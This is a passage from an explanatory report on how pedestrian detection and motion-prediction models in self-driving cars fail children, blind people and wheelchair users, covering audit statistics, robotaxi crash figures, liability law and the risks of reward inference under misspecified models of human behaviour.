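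Dividing by the area of the box exaggerates errors for children relative to adults, because a child's box has only about half the area of an adult's at the same distance. If a model is wrong by the same number of meters for both, the child's scaled error is about twice as large. To compare them, auditors need errors in meters for children and adults at similar distances, when the car is moving similarly. But *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) lists Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 among the major driving datasets without age labels.

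Comparisons between places have the same weakness. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) presents a dataset from Indian roads, on which existing models' mean squared error was up to 1,208 higher than on the standard datasets. People may be harder to predict in traffic with few signals or marked crossings. They may also walk closer to the car, which would raise the error in pixels even if the forecasts were equally accurate in meters.

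### Thousands of tracks from a few people

Children make up 0.9% of the 1,835 people in PIE and 1.4% of the 8,588 in TITAN, which is about 17 children in PIE and 120 in TITAN. These counts include the training data, so the number in the PIE test set must be smaller.

There are many more tracks than people because researchers cut each person's time on camera into overlapping pieces. If each two-second track starts one second after the last, a person in view for ten seconds supplies nine tracks. Rasouli's PIE test set has about 36,300 tracks, which would be about 20 per person even if the test set included everyone in the dataset.

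Xu and Wang compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the errors from smallest to largest and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test assumes that every observation is independent, but two overlapping tracks of one person are nearly the same event. Counting them separately makes the p-values too small. A rough correction divides the number of tracks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

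where m is the number of tracks per person and ρ is the correlation between errors for the same person.

For BiTraP-D on PIE and TITAN, the p-values for elderly people were below 10⁻¹⁵. With 20 tracks per person (m = 20) and a within-person correlation of 0.3 (ρ = 0.3), a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ becomes about 0.001. With 50 tracks per person, it becomes about 0.02. The difference would probably survive a proper correction, since the reported values were well below 10⁻¹⁵, but the evidence is much weaker than those values suggest. This calculation also doesn't account for the fact that several pedestrians can be in view during the same turn of the car.

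The report is also inconsistent about its tests, which the text describes as one-sided and a table caption describes as two-sided. If they were one-sided, they tested only whether a group did worse than adults, so they could not have found a significant advantage for elderly people on JAAD.

For children, the differences often weren't significant, especially on PIE and TITAN. Xu and Wang attribute this to the small number of children. That is reasonable up to a point, but their test exaggerates significance, and it counted tracks rather than children. If children also supplied 0.9% of the PIE test tracks, there were about 330 child tracks. With that many, a difference is significant once the child's track has the larger error in about 53% of random child-adult pairs.

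The most likely explanation is that forecasts for most child tracks in PIE were about as good as those for adults, while a few were terrible. Some errors on PIE reached nearly 100,000. One error that large among 330 tracks raises their mean by about 300, more than half of BiTraP's overall average. It has little effect on the Mann-Whitney test, which uses the rank of each error rather than its size.

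The 217% figure may describe only a handful of moments, possibly involving just one or two children. Those moments still matter, because a single very bad forecast can cause a car to hit someone. A better analysis would report the median and worst errors for each group, and would calculate uncertainty by resampling whole people instead of tracks. Xu and Wang did find that differences between age groups became more significant as the models predicted further ahead, as one would expect if the groups really move differently.

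### Blind pedestrians and off-the-shelf motion models

Models of 3D motion represent the joints of the body, so they could in principle learn how a person moves a cane or feels for the edge of the curb, which a box around the person can't show. BlindWays, the dataset from *Text to Blind Motion*, tests whether existing models do. Kim and colleagues note that many blind pedestrians don't face forward to signal that they are about to cross, and that some veer in open spaces or step into the road to get around an obstacle.

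Ten blind people and one with low vision walked eight routes in a city, using their own canes or guide dogs and following spoken directions from Google Maps. Each wore motion sensors and had another attached to their mobility aid. The routes included street crossings, stairs and open spaces. The team recorded 1,029 clips and kept 1,005 after removing those with tracking failures.

The main experiment tested motion generation rather than prediction. Two models, MotionGPT and one named HumanML3D after the dataset it was released with, received a written description of a clip, such as a man with a cane searching for a crossing button, and generated motion to match. The team compared versions trained on Motion-X alone, on BlindWays alone, and on Motion-X followed by BlindWays. Motion-X is a large general collection with no disabled participants.

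They judged realism by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate network converts each clip into a list of numerical features, and FID measures how far the average and spread of the generated clips' features are from those of real clips. A lower score is better, and real BlindWays clips score about 0.3. The table also gives the ADE for all joints and for particular parts of the body.

| Model | Training data | FID | All joints | Head | Arms | Mobility aid |
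|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanML3D | Motion-X | 11.2 | 3.23 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| MotionGPT | Motion-X | 15.0 | 3.51 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| HumanML3D | BlindWays | 3.3 | 3.36 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| MotionGPT | BlindWays | 5.1 | 3.41 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| HumanML3D | Both | 8.6 | 3.43 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| MotionGPT | Both | 10.3 | 3.50 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 0.60 |

Judged by FID, the off-the-shelf models generated unrealistic motion, and training on BlindWays made it much more realistic. The effect on joint errors was mixed. The motion became more accurate for the arms and the mobility aid but less accurate for the head. Across all joints, MotionGPT improved slightly and HumanML3D got slightly worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that Motion-X helps with the head because it contains more varied head movements.

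Pre-training on Motion-X before BlindWays often made results worse. FID was much worse than with BlindWays alone, and errors for the arms and the aid were higher than with either dataset alone. It did make HumanML3D's output more varied. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026) similarly finds that, for models that rate the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from gait, whether extra motion data helps depends on what it contains.

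BlindWays has no control group of sighted people walking the same routes in the same sensors, so it is hard to say how much the Motion-X models' poor scores have to do with blindness. The models may have scored badly partly because BlindWays uses a different recording system, or because most of their training motion had nothing to do with city streets. They might have done just as badly on sighted people walking those routes. Testing even ten sighted walkers would help separate these explanations.

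A second experiment did test prediction, giving models half a second of motion and a text description and having them forecast the next 9.5 seconds. The best model, MDN, had an ADE of 0.45, compared with 0.64 for assuming the person freezes in place. MotionGPT scored 3.01, far worse than the frozen pose, but its developers had also found it weak at this kind of task, so the score may have little to do with blindness.

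This experiment doesn't measure a gap between blind and sighted people either. The text gives the models another advantage a car wouldn't have, because annotators wrote it after watching the entire clip and it can reveal what the person is about to do.

Neither BlindWays nor Xu and Wang's audit covers wheelchair users, so neither can be used to test for the error in Treviranus's story. PMMA could supply tracks of people in wheelchairs, but Liu and colleagues used it to test detectors and tracking software, not motion forecasts.

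### Models made for particular groups

Nasr Esfahani, Song and Christensen (2023), in *A deep neural network approach for pedestrian trajectory prediction considering flow heterogeneity*, built a model that accounts for differences in how people with and without disabilities walk. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time while keeping a memory of earlier steps. A "Disability module" handles these differences, an "Environmental module" handles the surroundings, and a third module predicts the path. They trained and tested the model on data from large walking experiments that included people with disabilities, and report that it was more accurate than leading models, especially in mixed groups.

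This gives the model the kind of cue that was missing in the curb example. But the organizers of a walking experiment can record who has a disability, while a car would have to infer this from its sensors, and the detectors tested on PMMA were very poor at recognizing cane users. For people whose disability isn't visible, the cue might never be available.

Training separately on a group can also improve predictions of movement across a city. *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (2026) studied bike-share trips in Jersey City. Riders aged 65 or over stayed within a smaller area and had more regular habits than riders aged 18 to 35. Models trained mostly on other riders overestimated how far older people ranged, while models trained on older riders matched them much better. Predicting bike trips is very different from predicting movement over the next 1.5 seconds at a crossing, but the pattern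 is what one would expect when a small group behaves differently.

Another option is to record more of the behavior that is rare in ordinary footage. *A layered foundation for reliable trajectory forecasting*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, used virtual reality to record people in dangerous encounters with simulated cars. Adding these recordings to the training data reduced displacement error by 10.7% and the collision rate by 4.9% in scenes where people and vehicles interact. Virtual reality lets people step in front of a simulated car without risk, but the recordings still represent only those who take part.

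A car can also allow for the unpredictability of a group of pedestrians without predicting their paths any better. Pu and colleagues' system uses an AI model to classify a pedestrian in a camera image as a child, an adult or a senior, and the car applies a different braking margin to each. In simulation, this reduced conflicts by 60% for children and 54.5% for seniors compared with using the same margins for everyone. Those reductions depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated pedestrians to behave. The team also tested the system on real footage from PIE, but used only 24 scenes. Its prediction of whether the pedestrian would yield was correct in 87.5% of them.

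Most of these tests leave out detection errors. The audited models received boxes based on human annotations, but a real car's predictor depends on the car's own detector, and Li's audit found that detectors miss children far more often than adults. If the detector misses a child for several frames, even a predictor that treats all ages equally has less data on that child's movement. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* addresses part of this problem by running prediction models inside a complete driving system on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, an approach that an audit by age could also use.

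## Who is hurt when the prediction is wrong

A wrong forecast hurts nobody unless a car acts on it while someone is in the way. The harm a group can expect from such errors depends on five factors:

expected harm = exposure × error × no backup × no escape × severity

Exposure is how often members of the group come into a car's path. Error is the chance that the car's model then badly mispredicts what the person will do, and "no backup" is the chance that nothing else in the car corrects the mistake. "No escape" is the chance that the person can't get out of the way, and severity is how badly a collision injures them.

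The audits of detection and motion prediction measured only model error, and only for research models. Suppose that wheelchair users cross roads half as often as other pedestrians and that a car's model fails on them twice as often. Suppose also that the car's backups work equally well for everyone, but wheelchair users are 1.5 times as likely to be unable to get out of the way, and their injuries are 1.3 times as severe. Their expected harm is then 1.95 times as high per person (0.5 × 2 × 1 × 1.5 × 1.3) and 3.9 times as high per crossing, but an audit would show only the doubled failure rate.

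The factors can also affect one another. For *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026) watched a man on a mobility scooter cross a road in Delft, in the Netherlands. He couldn't mount the 11-centimeter curb on the far side, so he stopped in the road, backed up and took a run at it. Someone on foot could have stepped onto the sidewalk. The curb made it harder for him to get out of the way of traffic and made him reverse in the road, a movement few motion predictors will have been trained on.

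### From an audit to an injury

Anyone who argues that the measured gaps lead to injuries has to assume that carmakers' unpublished software has gaps like those in research models. Every detector in Li's audit missed children more often than adults, so a company that hasn't tested its own software for this gap has little reason to assume the gap isn't there.

The error also has to last long enough to delay braking. If a car is traveling at speed v, brakes at rate a and reacts t seconds late to someone at distance d, its speed on impact is given by

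impact speed² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

A low enough speed can make up for a detector that is slow to recognize some people. Suppose someone steps out 14 meters ahead of a car that can brake at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car stops just short of the person if it brakes at once. If the detector takes half a second longer to recognize them, or 15 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second, the car hits them at about 35 km/h. At 30 km/h, with the same delay, the car would stop with almost 5 meters to spare.

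Other sensors may catch what the camera misses. A car doesn't need to recognize a wheelchair user to brake for one, so lidar helps with many detection errors. It helps less with prediction errors like the one in Treviranus's story, because measuring a wheelchair's position doesn't show which way it will go until it starts to move. Backups also don't necessarily make outcomes more equal. If they catch 99% of the errors for every group, they remove 99% of the harm but leave the ratio of harm between groups unchanged.

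Even if all these assumptions hold, the people whose behavior a model predicts worst may still be safer around cars that use it than around human drivers. That depends on how well human drivers avoid hitting them now.

### The death rate with human drivers

Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated how many wheelchair users died as pedestrians in US road crashes from 2006 to 2012. No complete list existed. Federal crash records identified 185 deaths and a search of newspaper reports found 107, with 37 on both lists. The newspapers had therefore reported 20% of the deaths in the federal records. If the two lists are independent, they should also have reported about 20% of all such deaths. With a correction for small samples, the estimate is

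(185 + 1)(107 + 1) / (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528

This works out to 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users per year, 36% higher than the 1.52 per 100,000 in the general population. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 5% to 67% higher.

Xu and Wang cite wheelchair users' 36% higher pedestrian death rate as a comparison with people who don't use wheelchairs. BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015) correctly compares them with "the general public", but this hardly changes the figure because wheelchair users are only about 1% of the population. The rate is also per person rather than per trip, which matters more. If wheelchair users cross roads half as often as other people, their risk per crossing is about 2.7 times as high.

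The higher risk was concentrated among men. Those who used wheelchairs had a death rate of 3.95 per 100,000, compared with 2.15 for men in general. Women who used wheelchairs had a lower death rate than women in general, and wheelchair users aged 65 or over had a lower rate than their age group as a whole, but neither difference was statistically significant. These groups may have been out on the roads less, which the study couldn't measure.

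Human drivers often didn't react in time either. No braking or swerving was recorded in 76% of the crashes where records covered the driver's reaction, and police listed poor visibility of the wheelchair user as a factor in 15%. An automated car could therefore be much worse at noticing wheelchair users than at noticing other pedestrians and still hit fewer wheelchair users than human drivers do.

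Some road deaths would happen however well cars detected people. Boess and colleagues cite Dutch figures of about 38 deaths per year among users of motorized mobility aids, roughly 5% of all road deaths. More than half of these involved nobody else, and about a third involved another vehicle, so cars that never hit anyone would prevent only about 13 of the 38.

### What robotaxi crash figures can show

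Waymo's robotaxis drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five US areas through March 2026. Waymo reports six crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault, which is 93% fewer than the roughly 81 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. A later Waymo update gives the same percentage, with 87 fewer crashes than expected. The total distance had reached 271 million miles by September, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

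The estimate for human drivers comes from police records. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the estimate to include them. Without that increase, the estimate would be about 55 crashes and the reduction would still be 89%.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an IIHS study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits how far the figures apply to other roads, but it doesn't undermine the comparison on the mapped ones.

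In its June announcement, Waymo (2026) says this safety record extends to "the most vulnerable people on the road". But it divides those people only into pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and gives no figures by age or disability.

Even a breakdown would show little about wheelchair users, because there are so few crashes. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of the pedestrians injured by human drivers. Human drivers would then be expected to have 0.81 such crashes in 220.6 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous to wheelchair users, there would still be a 44% chance (e^−0.81) of no such crash over that distance. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are less dangerous to wheelchair users than human drivers are, Waymo would need to drive about 816 million miles without injuring one.

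The figures are a little more informative about children. If 10% of the pedestrians injured were children, human drivers would have injured about eight children. Even if all six of Waymo's crashes involved children, that would be fewer than expected, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Such a breakdown would also require better records. Federal data identified wheelchair use in only 185 of the estimated 528 deaths in Kraemer and Benton's study. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, in which another car knocked a bicycle into a stationary robotaxi. The report lists a cyclist and a pedestrian but gives no age or disability for either.

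In January 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact. In the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. This comparison is evidence that the car braked quickly, but NHTSA also wanted to know whether it should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have been going slower before the child appeared, which the comparison leaves out because it assumes the same starting speed.

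NHTSA had also begun investigating Waymo in 2025 over cars that passed stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some of the company's problems have continued after a software fix.

Crash and injury counts also leave out near misses, such as when a wheelchair user brakes hard to avoid a robotaxi. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

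### Who gains and who pays

Pedestrians don't choose to have robotaxis on their streets, but they can benefit from them. Waymo estimates that its cars had avoided 707 injury crashes by March 2026, 76 of which would have injured a pedestrian. Most of the others would have been collisions between vehicles, so both Waymo's customers and people in other cars benefited.

Whether a group has a complaint depends on what its risk is compared with. Suppose human drivers injure 10 people on foot and 14 wheelchair users per 100 million crossings by each group, and one robotaxi fleet reduces these numbers to 1 and 7. Wheelchair users are safer than before, but their risk is now seven times that of people on foot instead of 1.4 times. Suppose a second fleet injures 1 person on foot and 20 wheelchair users. Replacing human drivers with that fleet would make people on foot safer but injure more wheelchair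 users.

If wheelchair users make 1% of crossings, the first fleet reduces pedestrian injuries by 89% overall and the second by 88%. The second fleet is clearly worse, but a city could not tell which one it has from published totals or from an audit of miss rates, which doesn't include the human drivers' record. It would need injury rates by group for both robotaxis and human drivers.

### Detours, reflectors and eye contact

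A pedestrian who doesn't trust the cars can avoid the streets where they drive, which prevents injuries but has drawbacks. The Delft study shows how much wheelchair users already do to stay safe around human drivers. Boess and colleagues interviewed 11 of them in 2023 and watched six use the crossing with the high curbs. Two took the direct route both ways, two made a detour to lower curbs both ways, and two made the detour in one direction only.

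All 11 described ways they stay safe, most often by being extra vigilant, following traffic rules and making themselves visible, for instance with yellow reflectors. Some checked unfamiliar routes before setting out, and nearly all preferred to stay in when it rained. The study recruited people who travel independently, mostly by approaching them on the street, so it would have missed anyone who had already stopped going out.

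Some of these strategies may not work with automated cars. One participant waited for eye contact with drivers before crossing, and the interviewer saw two others look steadily at a driver and then acknowledge the driver for giving way. A robotaxi has no driver to look at. Boess and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which wheelchair users checked whether automated vehicles had recognized them, but they can't tell if the car gives no sign. Reflectors might backfire, as reflective clothing did with two of the cars in the IIHS night test.

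These adaptations also make the problem harder to detect. Participants preferred to appear confident and independent, and Boess and colleagues warn that difficulties are likely to go unreported because people compensate for them. If half of a city's wheelchair users stopped crossing in front of robotaxis, injuries among them would fall by about half even if the software had not improved, and an operator looking only at crash counts could mistake the drop for progress.

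### Who must answer for the failure

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety overall. Taken alone, the second aim would allow a fleet that injures more wheelchair users if total injuries fell. The first aim gives those wheelchair users a stronger argument, because the Highway Code tells drivers to take particular care around children and disabled pedestrians. A car that regularly failed to do so would not be driving like a careful and competent person, even if its overall safety record were good.

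Neither aim requires companies to report results by group. The Act does require authorities, before they grant a permit for an automated passenger service, to consider whether the permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. That provision doesn't cover people outside the vehicle.

In Britain, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate an injured pedestrian without proof that anyone was at fault. The insurer can pay less if the pedestrian was partly to blame, and it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This helps the injured person, but when each claim is paid separately, people may never notice that a car keeps hitting the same kind of person.

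In a claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the car would be defective if it was less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". A lawyer could argue that people are entitled to expect a car to detect children about as reliably as adults, though a court might consider only whether the car was safe overall. Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have been expected to discover the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The published audits make that defense harder to use in cases involving children, but they help wheelchair users less because hardly anyone has tested how well cars detect them.

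Discrimination law fits the problem badly. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by businesses that provide services, but a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi isn't trying to use its service. The Act also excludes children from its ban on age discrimination in services, although the evidence of a detection gap is strongest for them. Public bodies must consider equality in their decisions, so ministers have to think about unequal risks when they write the safety principles, but this duty doesn't guarantee any particular result.

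In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve driving software before it is used on the road. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. Its standard for automatic emergency braking, as issued in 2024, includes tests with adult and child-sized dummies but none with a wheelchair. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers disabled people who want to ride in robotaxis much more clearly than it covers disabled pedestrians crossing in front of them.

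State product-liability law may help pedestrians more. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue over defective cars without proving negligence. It reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose another. The same reasoning applies to pedestrians hit by robotaxis. But an injured pedestrian may still have to show that the design was defective, and the company holds most of the evidence about how its software treats different groups.

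To change this, Moura proposes outside audits of the software, carried out partly by disabled people, and rules that don't put the burden of proof on the people most affected. The brief also calls for crash dummies that represent disabled people and for tests of situations especially dangerous to them. Such tests could detect a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas crash figures might not reveal it until the cars have driven hundreds of millions more miles. Regulators would also have to require crash reports to record age and mobility aids so that the test results could be checked against crashes on real roads.

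## Inferring what a person wants with the wrong model of how they act

The audits of detection and motion prediction tested models of what people look like and where they go. Some systems also estimate what a person wants, so that they can help in situations where nobody has shown them what to do. This task, called reward inference or often inverse reinforcement learning, is to work out a person's goals from their behavior, given an assumption about how goals lead to behavior. Researchers usually write the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

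*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives reasons to infer a reward function instead of copying the behavior. A reward function is often a shorter description of the behavior and can carry over to new situations. For example, developers have inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars in environments the cars hadn't encountered.

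The assumption about how a person acts matters as much as the data. When that assumption is wrong, which researchers call misspecification, the system may predict the person's actions well and still be wrong about what they want.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The Boltzmann-rational model, the usual assumption, gives the probability that a person chooses option c from a set of options C:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

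Here r(c) is how rewarding option c is to the person, and β measures how reliably they choose the more rewarding options. At β = 0 they are equally likely to choose any option, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. With β = 1 and two options whose rewards differ by 3, a person chooses the better one about 95% of the time.

To infer rewards, a system applies this formula in reverse. It multiplies the initial probability of each possible reward function by the probability of the observed choices under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The calculation requires values for β and C, neither of which is visible in the data, so developers have to choose them or give the system a way to estimate them.

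### Five trips up a ramp

In an invented example, a wheelchair user travels to the same place five times, always by a five-minute route that has a ramp and goes through a park. Another route takes two minutes but has steps. A system assumes that both routes were open to the person, that β = 1, and that each minute of travel lowers the person's utility by 1. It compares the explanation that the person has no particular liking for the park with the explanation that going through the park raises their utility by 6.

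| | No liking for the park | Park worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the ramp | −5 | +1 |
| Reward of the steps | −2 | −2 |
| Chance of taking the ramp once | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Chance of taking it five times in a row | 0.000024% | 78.4% |

Each trip multiplies the odds in favor of the second explanation by e³, or about 20. Five trips multiply them by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Even if the system started at 1,000 to 1 against the person liking the park, it would end at more than 3,000 to 1 in favor.

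If the person could only use the ramp, the set C contains only one option. The formula gives that option a probability of 100% under both explanations, so the five trips provide no evidence about the park.

More data makes the mistake worse, as it did in Treviranus's account. After ten trips, the odds would be about 10 trillion to 1. A lower β would weaken the conclusion, but the model would still count the trips as evidence that the person likes the park.

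Auditing the system's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system expects the person to take the ramp and they always do. The problem would show up only when something changed. If the city opened a flat two-minute route, the system would give a 95% chance that the person would keep going through the park, and might direct them that way, even though someone with no liking for the park would have a 95% chance of choosing the new route.

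The system does much better if it allows for some doubt about which options the person has. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the person can't use the steps and even odds that they like the park. The odds that they like the park rise to about 79 to 1 after five trips but fall to about 10 to 1 after 50, because someone who could use the steps but preferred the park would probably have taken the steps at least once by then.

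### Why behavior alone can't settle it

The ramp example has two unknowns, what the person wants and how they come to act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation). An observer can see only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy.

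Further observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do at each moment.

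Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally simple, with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of what that function rewards. In the Boltzmann-rational model, for example, behavior depends only on β multiplied by reward, so a person who likes the park and has β = 1 behaves exactly like a person who dislikes it just as much and has β = −1. Developers sensibly exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive, but they can't derive that requirement from the person's behavior.

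Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by arguing that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Part of their case is not proven, because the argument that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is mostly qualitative, and the results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language.

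Given this result, reward inference is still possible, but someone has to choose the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about what is rational differ both between and within cultures. An assumption that looks obvious to a developer may therefore fit some people much worse than others.

### Actions, information and plans

*Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes three things a system can get wrong about a person. The first is which actions the person can take. If a system's model wrongly includes an action that was unavailable to someone, the system may infer that they strongly preferred not to take it. This is the error in the ramp example.

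A system can also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed might infer that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee. It could make the same mistake about a pedestrian who can't see a "sidewalk closed" sign.

This kind of error has a possible remedy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people who judged pairs of paths taken by a robot. Both wanted the same thing, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side of the grid. The paper still recovered their shared reward function from either person's choices by assuming that people judge an unfinished path partly by what they expect to happen next, even if that expectation is wrong.

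The third is the person's long-term plans. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One model assumed that she planned optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did finish it, that probability returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed all her behavior to noise. A second model, which allowed for people giving extra weight to immediate effort, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

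They also explain why accurate prediction is a poor test of whether a system has correctly inferred what someone wants. Suppose a person does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A system that assumes they enjoy boring jobs will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal but gets some details wrong could easily score lower, so training for accuracy could favor the first. Average loss gives little weight to small groups in a similar way, except that here the rare case is one day in a person's life.

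### Which mistakes about options do the most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the first of these errors in detail. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

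They divided such mistakes into five classes, based on how the assumed options differ from the real ones and whether the person could choose the best option in either set. They tested each class on four simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from the options they really had, and a robot used that path to infer how much the person cared about lava and about time. The last column shows the mean regret, which is the reward lost by using the wrong set of options instead of the right one. A negative number means the wrong set happened to help.

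| Class | Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

B3 was by far the worst class. In it, the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. The robot then concludes that the person wanted whatever made that choice bad. In one example, a simulated person who disliked both lava and long paths had only poor options and took the less bad one. Every path in the robot's set was shorter or had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted both lava and a long path.

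The experiment shows that B3 can occasionally be disastrous, but its average regret is much less certain than the mechanism. The median regret was zero in every class, and the worst of the 24 B3 results, at 24.7, accounts for about half the total.

The ramp example belongs to B2, since the system's set includes the real option and a better one that the person can't use. Freedman and colleagues argue that B2 avoids the worst outcome as long as the person really has at least two options, because the robot's set then includes something worse than what they chose. But if the person has only one usable route, the ramp is the worst option in the system's set, and the system draws the kind of backward conclusion otherwise found only in B3.

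This matters for their suggestion that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. That makes B3 less likely, but in the ramp example the extra option caused the error. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumptions about the options with the person. This would work better, because the robot would learn more from one question about the steps than from any number of further trips.

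They also prove that some of these mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order, the expected regret is zero. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other. The mistakes are less likely to cancel out for disabled people, because a designer who has non-disabled people in mind will tend to make the same mistake every time, assuming options that a disabled person doesn't have.

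### How wrong can a slightly wrong model be?

No model of human behavior is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging.

Both theorems compare the person's real policy (π*) with the one the system assumes (π̃). They measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from using the assumed policy to predict what the person does. The extra log loss of 0.72 nats per blind pedestrian in the curb example is a KL divergence. The numbers that define the true reward function are θ*, and the system's estimate of them is θ̃.

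The first theorem covers problems in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any assumed policy, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is then a possible person whose policy stays within that limit in every situation, but for whom the estimate is badly wrong:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest possible squared distance between two reward functions

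The proof relies on a person who acts almost exactly as the model expects, except that they are far more likely to take the observed actions. In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the system sees them choose 1. It infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low ones but greatly overrate a tiny range of values around 1. That range is so narrow that their behavior hardly differs overall from what the model would predict for someone who likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed actions, which may not be representative of what the person usually does.

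The second theorem rules out such quirks by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead them to choose vanilla. The expected error then has a limit:

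E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between π* and π̃

The average covers the situations the person actually gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the policies respond to changes in the reward. If behavior would be nearly the same under very different rewards, c is small and the limit is loose.

With plenty of data, the system picks the reward with the lowest log loss under its assumed policy. Log-concavity means the loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from that reward. At the true reward, the loss is above the lowest possible level by exactly the KL divergence, so the squared distance between the two rewards is at most 2/c times that divergence.

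Log-concavity doesn't always hold, even for sensible behavior. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The theorem also assumes that only one reward function fits the behavior best.

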